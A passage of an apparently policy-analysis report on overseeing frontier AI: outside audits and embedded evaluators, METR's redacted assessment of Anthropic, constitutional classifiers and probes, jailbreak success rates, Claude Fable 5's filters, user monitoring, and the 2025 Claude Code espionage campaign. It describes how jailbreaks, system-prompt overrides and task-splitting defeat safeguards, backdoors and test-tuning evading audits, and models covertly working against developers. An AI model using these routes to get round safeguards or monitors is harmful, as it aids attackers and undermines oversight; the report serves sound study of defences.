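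- **Red:** the developer suspends the release because the model has crossed a danger line, for instance in biological or cyber attacks.

These limits should apply to open models at a lower level of ability than to closed ones, because developers of open models cannot fall back on filters or bans. Developers should judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could make of it rather than by how it behaves on release. Open models that surpass the best closed ones would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit. The framework has no legal force. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, its developer can only help others limit the damage.

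This puts Z.AI closer to Anthropic, which also wants testing before release, than to the letter's signatories. Waiting for demonstrated harm, as the signatories would, is risky when nobody can undo the release.

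## The case for closed models under independent inspection

Some researchers accept that a company may keep a model behind an interface, but they want outsiders to inspect the model and report what they find, rather than take the company's word that its safeguards work. Casper, Kolt and colleagues made this case in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). By then, the publicly known outside audits of the leading closed models had relied mainly on black-box access, in which auditors send a model requests and read its answers. Companies had lobbied to keep access limited. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

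### What an inspector can find at each level

| Access | What the inspector gets | A fault it can reveal that the row above would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Requests and answers | (Starting point: harmful or false answers to the requests tried) |
| Grey-box | Some internal data as well, such as how likely the model thought each possible next word | A refusal that the model came close to not giving |
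| White-box | All the weights and activations (the values a model calculates while answering), and the ability to retrain it | A dangerous ability that safety training has hidden |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, internal test results and help from staff | Illegal material in the training data, or a risky shortcut during development |

Black-box testers can prove that a model has a fault by producing it, but they cannot prove that it has none, because nobody can try every possible request. They would miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behavior, unless they happened to try the trigger. They also cannot study the filters separately from the model, so they may think the model is avoiding harmful outputs when the filters are blocking them. A developer that knows the tests can adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

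Casper and colleagues use political flattery to show what white-box access adds. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a chatbot panders to liberal and conservative users. With black-box access, the inspector can only collect answers and look for pandering. An inspector who can read the model's activations can also check whether they reveal the user's politics. If they do not, the model probably cannot adjust its answers to suit the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than a set of harmless answers, but it is not proof, because methods for reading activations are still imperfect.

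The last row of the table describes a different kind of access, because someone who has only documents cannot test the model. Documents and data help most with finding causes. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked.

Black-box testing is still useful in a deeper inspection. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit, because it shows how the system behaves in practice, works on any model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Testers can learn more from it if the provider turns off the filters. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, has completed more than 40 evaluations. NIST, its parent agency, reports that developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards.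 These versions let CAISI see what a model could do if its safeguards failed.

Some faults lie in systems that customers never touch. A staff member from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR repeated the exercise at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. METR reports that both exercises, whose results were published in March and October 2026, uncovered several new vulnerabilities.

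### What documents alone can show

Most outsiders can see only what companies choose to publish. Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) graded them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

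A careful reader can judge how much a company has promised. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure them. Most avoided firm commitments on the largest decisions, for example by saying that they "may consider" a pause in development. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also compared successive versions of the companies' commitments and found some that companies had weakened without a clear explanation.

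The grades do not show whether a company keeps its promises. A careless company with a precise policy would score higher than a careful one with a vague policy. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that they graded whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. The grades are therefore a reasonable measure of how far outsiders could hold a company to its commitments, but a poor measure of how safe its models are.

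Inspectors who see a developer's private documents can find faults in its public ones. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on an internal survey about how people used its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the unpublished material that Anthropic supplied, including the survey questions, details of follow-up with participants, and an internal review of the report. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It considered the survey weak evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions. A reader who had not seen the questions could not have made all of these criticisms.

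### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in an essay that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. According to a passage of the essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the evaluators would check that the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei cited banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. Anthropic immediately committed to the plan. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for a possible law, alongside required risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace of development at the frontier.

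On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a broader but looser promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

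The companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the consultancy Accenture, and METR, which received the employee-like access. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said access is not enough without skilled evaluators and tests that others can repeat.

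Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. However, Anthropic can require redactions, so METR may be able to publish a verdict but not the reasons for it.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six at the company for four months. It will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces, are unusually specific:

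- Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess.
- OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.
- Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
- If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

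The rule on employees could matter a great deal, because staff are likely to know about problems that nobody wrote down. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least report the refusal, which would warn readers.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has not kept chief executive Sam Altman's promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI gives each assessor the resources needed for an agreed task. METR, for instance, can set its own priorities within one large training run. This access is deep but narrow, so it would not help an assessor find a problem in a part of the company that nobody had thought to include. Goodfire's work is less like an audit, since its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers.

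### How independent are the evaluators?

Gyges argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it was too close to the company, had too few staff, and had only such authority as Anthropic could revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that in financial auditing, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

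The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic is serious, but METR has publicly criticised the company, rejecting the reasoning in the February risk report. It also does not depend on Anthropic's fees. It took no payment for its autumn assessment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, and in August METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments.

Evaluators' lack of authority is harder to answer. A bank cannot dismiss its regulator, but Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR whenever it wants. Even if a company never ends such an arrangement, evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be tactful. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a partial remedy, a law requiring leading developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Governments and industry would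 set standards for evaluators and ensure they had funding and sufficient access. Developers would apparently still pick the evaluator. Whether governments should have the power to demand access themselves is a separate legal question.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

The first large test of these arrangements concerned how much AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

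METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. In its main measurement, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of tests grew 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to such tests than other companies' are.

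Readers have little means of checking the findings in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that it was withholding confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR could still disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it could share its broadest conclusions about risk.

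Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since evidence about what speeds up AI research could help a competitor speed up its own, and a faster race could make everyone less safe. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and Anthropic chose what to remove. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it, and outsiders can't tell how different. Readers still drew strong conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away.

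Redactions had mattered much less in METR's earlier work. METR (2025) compared the complete and public drafts of an Anthropic report on sabotage and judged the cuts justified on balance. For a similar review in March 2026, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Companies will probably want to hide more of an assessment when more of it deals with how they make progress.

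Even so, the inspection revealed uncertainty that the public documents had obscured. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

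The public sentence was arithmetically defensible but misleading as a summary. METR's measurement of progress had a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so evidence of this kind could hardly distinguish 1.97 from 2. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. No number of requests to Claude would have uncovered the problem, because it lay in how Anthropic had described its evidence.

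### Secrecy and security

Providers object that inspection can leak information. Anthropic says that some of what it knows could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. Casper and colleagues answer that companies can allow deep inspection while keeping the weights on their own servers. For example, the company could run an outsider's analysis code, as Shevlane proposed. The inspector could develop the code on a mock model first. Inspectors could also work on site in a secure room, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. Contracts and professional rules could penalize leaks, as they do in financial auditing.

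None of this removes the risk. Some internal data could let an inspector reconstruct the weights, and researchers have not settled how to make remote access both flexible and safe. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But companies already trust thousands of employees with the same secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be a greater danger to trade secrets than evaluators are, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

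These precautions answer the objection to giving inspectors access better than the objection to publishing their findings. METR saw Anthropic's evidence, but what everyone else may see is still disputed. Casper and colleagues recommend a process for settling disagreements over what an inspector may request. A referee could rule on redactions in a similar way, so that the company under inspection would no longer decide them alone.

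Government inspection is not necessarily more open than METR's, whose readers know who did the work and roughly what is missing. In August 2026 the Cato Institute (2026) objected that, under the Trump administration's unpublished framework for testing new models, the public would not know who the evaluators were, what criteria they used or how they reached their decisions.

The legal protections that Casper and colleagues describe mostly protect the company's secrets. Independent researchers who test a model through an ordinary account also need protection, because trying to break a safeguard looks like misuse and the provider can close the account. A legal safe harbor would protect people who test in good faith and report what they find. Anthropic's proposed law would help qualified evaluators get access, but a university researcher without that status would still depend on the provider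 to tolerate the testing.

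## Whether filters stop deliberate misuse

The system prompt is the weakest control a provider places around a hosted model against a determined user, because the model processes it and the user's request as one text. Developers train models to give the provider's instructions more weight, but this is only a learned tendency. CFG notes that overriding it takes little technical knowledge, because the user only has to write ordinary sentences.

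Refusal training has a similar weakness. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets a model to give what its safeguards should block. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a collection of jailbreaks on a model protected only by its training, and the model refused 14% of them. With classifiers added, the system refused more than 95%.

### How a classifier learns what to block

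Sharma's team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that sorts topics into permitted and restricted. The rules on chemical weapons permit topics such as high-school chemistry and common medications, and restrict topics such as acquiring and purifying controlled chemicals. A model without refusal training then wrote sample requests and answers for each category. The team multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them as known jailbreaks, and used a model to generate new attacks. They also added harmless material from contractors so that the classifiers would learn not to block ordinary questions. Finally, they trained the classifiers, which are themselves language models, on the labelled examples to tell permitted content from restricted content. When a new danger appears, the company can edit the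 rules and repeat the process.

The finished system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. After each token of an answer, the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold.

To make early estimates useful, the team penalized the classifier's mistakes after every token, not just at the end. For an answer of *T* tokens, let *y* be 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if not, and let *p*ₖ be the classifier's estimate of *y* after *k* tokens. The main part of the penalty is the sum of BCE(*y*, *p*ₖ) from *k* = 1 to *T*. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a standard measure of error that grows steeply when a confident estimate is wrong.

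The provider chooses the threshold. A low one stops more harmful answers but interrupts more harmless ones.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests. The attackers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give, or more than six in about the same detail. One attacker seemed to have succeeded, but had benefited from a bug that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

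That early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The 95% figure comes from a later version, which raised refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The team tested this more practical version with automated evaluations instead of a public contest, so the best evidence that people could not break the classifiers comes from the earlier version.

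### A cheaper design

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried to reduce these drawbacks. They first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together, since an answer is easier to judge alongside the request. This gave better protection but increased the computation needed for filtering by half.

They then put a classifier that uses little compute in front of the one that uses more. The first checks everything, and the second checks only what the first flags. Because a flag from the first leads to a second check rather than a refusal, the system can tolerate many false alarms from the first.

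In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the model's activations into a score. The model already computes these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one of Google's Gemma models, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which combined the probe's score, weighted at 55%, with a classifier's score, weighted at 45%. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

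A probe needs access to the model's internals, so a business that builds on someone else's API cannot add one. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's Opus 5 also runs a probe on every request.

The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak is "serious" if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half as many of the expected details as an unprotected model would give.

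| Design | Computing cost (original = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

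The drop in cost is the best supported of these results. If the original pair still added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the final design would add less than 1%, and expense would be a weak reason for a provider not to use filters.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. The improvement is smaller in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, where the older design's rate was 0.073% and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

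The evidence on robustness is limited because testers found so few serious jailbreaks. If the final design were no better than the original, testers would find about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The final design is probably stronger, but there were too few jailbreaks to show by how much. The results also depend on who is attacking. No participant in the paid program found a universal jailbreak for the third design in the table, but experts outside the program did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

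### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by how long its experts take to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first system. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies defend against more heavily than most other kinds of misuse.

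AISI had by then found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Filters therefore only delay experts. Needing seven hours of expert work to find a jailbreak would deter most people who act on impulse, and AISI expects novices to need far longer than its own staff. A government weapons program or an organized criminal group could easily spare the time.

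Newer results give little reason to think that experts now need much longer. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the work, expert hours become a less useful measure of safety, since computing time may replace some of them. Later that year, AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that it worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks. Hosting the model let OpenAI quickly update its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

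Protection also varies widely between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while breaking those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model.

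More capable models aren't automatically harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. It attributes the rest mainly to how much effort each company puts into its defences. A company with weak filters could therefore improve them by copying designs that others have published. But an attacker blocked by one company can go to another whose model is nearly as good.

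The security company Gray Swan tests new models as they come out. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds:

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are low for a single attempt, but attackers can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 24 attempts for an even chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards, and 11 for Gemini 4 Neon's. Real attempts are not independent, and one success gives an attacker much less than a universal jailbreak would. Still, repeated attempts make a success more likely, so a filter works better when the provider also notices them and closes the account.

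### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic relied on filters to make Claude Fable 5, an unusually capable model, safe for public release on June 9, 2026. In April, it had limited an earlier model of similar ability to a small group of organisations because it considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* points out that the public version came less than three months later. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

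Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Claude Opus 4.8 answered the requests they flagged. A user whose harmless question was flagged by mistake therefore still got a competent answer, which makes mistakes less harmful and broad blocking easier for a company to justify.

Anthropic reported at launch that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure includes justified blocks and counts whole sessions, each of which may contain many requests, so it is not an error rate. It also doesn't show the large differences between users. Because Anthropic initially diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, a microbiologist would have triggered fallbacks far more often than a novelist, who might never have triggered one.

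Many of the wrongful blocks were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. In cybersecurity, the classifiers block clearly dangerous requests, such as one to build a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security flaws, which could come from a defender or an attacker. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably innocent but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model, so that an attacker who got slightly past the filter would usually reach only harmless material.

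The classifiers did well in tests at launch. Fable made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests when testers did not try to get around the classifiers. It also refused every harmful cybersecurity request that an outside partner sent in a single message, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. A program that paid outsiders to find weaknesses produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours.

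But AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all such jailbreaks. The company says it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop attackers before they use them at scale. Its case for releasing Fable therefore depends on monitoring as well as filters.

Critics also object to what Anthropic chose to filter. Besides distillation, Fable's classifiers cover requests about building advanced AI. *Behold Mythos!*, also from DeepLearning.AI, argues that this restricts people who might compete with Anthropic, and compares it to Microsoft forbidding developers to write rival programs on Windows. Anthropic has a safety reason for blocking distillation, since someone could release the copied abilities without safeguards. But the same filter also protects Anthropic's revenue, so it deserves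 more scrutiny than a filter for biological weapons.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Even an accurate filter blocks far more harmless requests than harmful ones if harmful requests are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. The filter would block 95 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones.

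The filter catches 95 harmful requests and misses 5. It also blocks 0.5% of the almost 10 million harmless requests, or about 50,000, so only one in 527 blocked requests is harmful. The table compares this filter with a more precise one and with one that has a wider safety margin.

| Hypothetical filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of all blocks |
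|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly blocks 0.5% | 95 | 5 | 50,000 | 1 in 527 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly blocks 0.05% | 95 | 5 | 5,000 | 1 in 54 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly blocks 2% | 99 | 1 | 200,000 | 1 in 2,021 |

A provider that banned every user its filter flagged would therefore punish hundreds of innocent people for each guilty one. A fallback is more proportionate because the provider does not have to decide whether the user meant harm.

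The wider margin in the last row catches four more harmful requests than the first filter, but it also wrongly blocks about 150,000 more requests. That would be absurd if the four harmful requests were for insulting poems, but it could be justified if one of them would have helped someone start an epidemic. Providers should therefore set different thresholds for different dangers. But the people wrongly blocked are mostly those who work in the filtered field, including researchers who develop vaccines and treatments.

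Biology is especially difficult to filter because beneficial research often involves dangerous substances. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. If they had asked a model for help with that work, their questions could have looked much like those of someone planning a poisoning.

### The biology revision

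In August 2026, Anthropic revised Fable's biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and then retrained the classifier on new data. Users can now get Fable's help with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework. Requests for help with professional research in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back.

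The reduction shows how broad the first filter was. If the new classifier blocks nothing that the old one allowed, Anthropic now considers it safe for Fable to answer about 85% of the biology requests it had been diverting. Anthropic defends the broad filter by saying that the alternative was to withhold Fable from everyone for weeks or months.

A provider can reduce wrongful blocks by making its classifier more accurate or by making it more permissive, which lets more harmful requests through. Anthropic says its classifier became better at telling benign requests from risky ones, and that it verified that the new version still generally blocks harmful and dual-use requests. But it did not publish the share of harmful requests each version misses, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the reduction in wrongful blocks came from better accuracy and how much from a looser standard.

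### Grading jailbreaks

Since some jailbreaks will always get through, companies and governments need to know which ones matter. Anthropic distinguishes three levels:

- **Minor:** the user gets past the classifier but reaches only the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous material.
- **Narrow harmful:** the user unblocks one specific harmful behavior.
- **Universal:** the user unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviors.

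In June, Anthropic considered every jailbreak reported for Fable to be minor, partly because the wide margin made a successful jailbreak more likely to yield something harmless. Jailbreak counts are therefore a poor way to compare companies. A company with a cautious filter may have more reported jailbreaks than one with a lax filter, even if attackers gain less from them.

Anthropic proposed a finer scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

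| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models or other common tools can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for a few narrow tasks | It works for many different kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

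The first criterion applies the idea of marginal risk to jailbreaks. In June, Amazon researchers reported a bypass that led Anthropic to build another classifier. That bypass would score low on this criterion because weaker models could find the same software flaws.

The scale would help a company decide what to repair first, but a score can go out of date. Discoverability can jump from low to high overnight if someone posts the technique online, and capability gain falls as other models catch up. The June proposal also did not include a method for combining the scores. If they were averaged, a universal jailbreak for biological weapons that only a few specialists could find might get a middling result, although it could be the most dangerous of all. A company that scores failures of its own safeguards also has a conflict of interest, because a low score makes the failure look less serious.

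### The November 2026 pause

In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei explained that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Separately from the pause, Amodei announced in the same essay a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the delay is meant to give the company time to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, including how well it follows users' intentions. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100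 others.

Anthropic left its existing models available during the release pause, so it presumably still considers their classifiers adequate. The pause therefore does not mean that Fable's filters have failed. But a filter that is adequate for one model may not be adequate for the next. If a new model doubles the harm that each successful misuse can do, its provider has to halve the number of successes to keep the total harm the same. Since experts can still find universal jailbreaks in hours or days, it is reasonable to doubt that filters will improve as quickly as the models they protect.

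The pause also shows that a company may now delay releasing a model until its filters are ready. Anthropic has accepted lost sales because its classifiers were not ready, which is evidence against the suspicion that companies use filters only for show. However, Anthropic sets its own standard and will decide when it has met that standard. Its competitors do not have to wait. OpenAI and Google both released new models in November, and Gray Swan's testers broke the safeguards on both.

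## Whether monitoring users catches misuse, and what it costs in privacy

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 expecting that some people would get past its filters, and it counted on catching them before they did much harm. To do that, a provider has to look beyond a single request. A filter may detect that a question about a company's network is ambiguous, but not that the same user has asked about thirty other companies that week.

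### What logs add

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives examples of misuse that becomes visible only across many requests. An attacker may retry a forbidden request hundreds of times, or run an espionage or extortion campaign in which each step looks like routine technical work.

Logs help because weak evidence from many requests adds up. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and a classifier flags 10% of an attacker's requests but 2% of anyone else's. Each flag multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by 5 (10 ÷ 2), and each unflagged request multiplies them by about 0.92 (90 ÷ 98). The table shows how the odds change for a user whose requests are flagged 10% of the time.

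| Requests examined together | Flags | Chance that the user is an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 10 | 31% |
| 200 | 20 | 99.95% |

In this example, a single flag is almost no evidence of misuse, but twenty in 200 requests are close to conclusive, because an ordinary user would have about four. But the example assumes that all non-attackers behave alike. A professional who tests companies' defences may trigger as many flags as a criminal, in which case the number of flags won't distinguish them. The reviewer then needs to know who the user is and whether the target agreed to the test.

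A provider that finds one account in an operation can also search its logs for others doing related work, and for signs that banned users have come back under another name.

### From detection to referral

At OpenAI, an automated system picks out conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt someone, and a small team reads them. The reviewers can ban the account and pass the case to the police. OpenAI described this process in 2025, midway through a long blog post about mental health. Many users had not realised that staff might read their chats, and Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* recorded their anger.

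Anthropic's business customers have somewhat more protection. By default, none of its staff can read the conversations it retains under its policy for its strongest models. A small group of approved reviewers may open a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

Monitoring can fail at every stage. The software may miss a dangerous user, or a reviewer who sees only the text may misjudge one. A banned user can open another account. The police hear only about cases that meet the company's threshold for reporting.

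### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the fullest public account of monitoring that caught misuse. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic attributes the group to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

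People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, including finding weaknesses, exploiting them and sorting the stolen data. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second. Claude sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

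The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into tasks that looked legitimate individually, and filters are least useful against attacks split up this way. The operators were eventually detected because of how long and how intensively they kept going.

Anthropic does not disclose when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long it ran before detection. The company concedes that the deception worked long enough for the group to launch its attacks. After detecting the attacks, it spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. It later expanded its detection of cyberattacks, improved its classifiers and began work on systems to catch such attacks earlier.

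Monitoring caught the misuse in this case, but not soon enough to prevent the intrusions, and the bans could not reverse them. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to some networks to other teams, who may have had no further need of Claude. The warnings to victims probably helped more than the bans, since a company that knows about intruders can lock them out whatever tools they use next.

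### What the threat reports leave out

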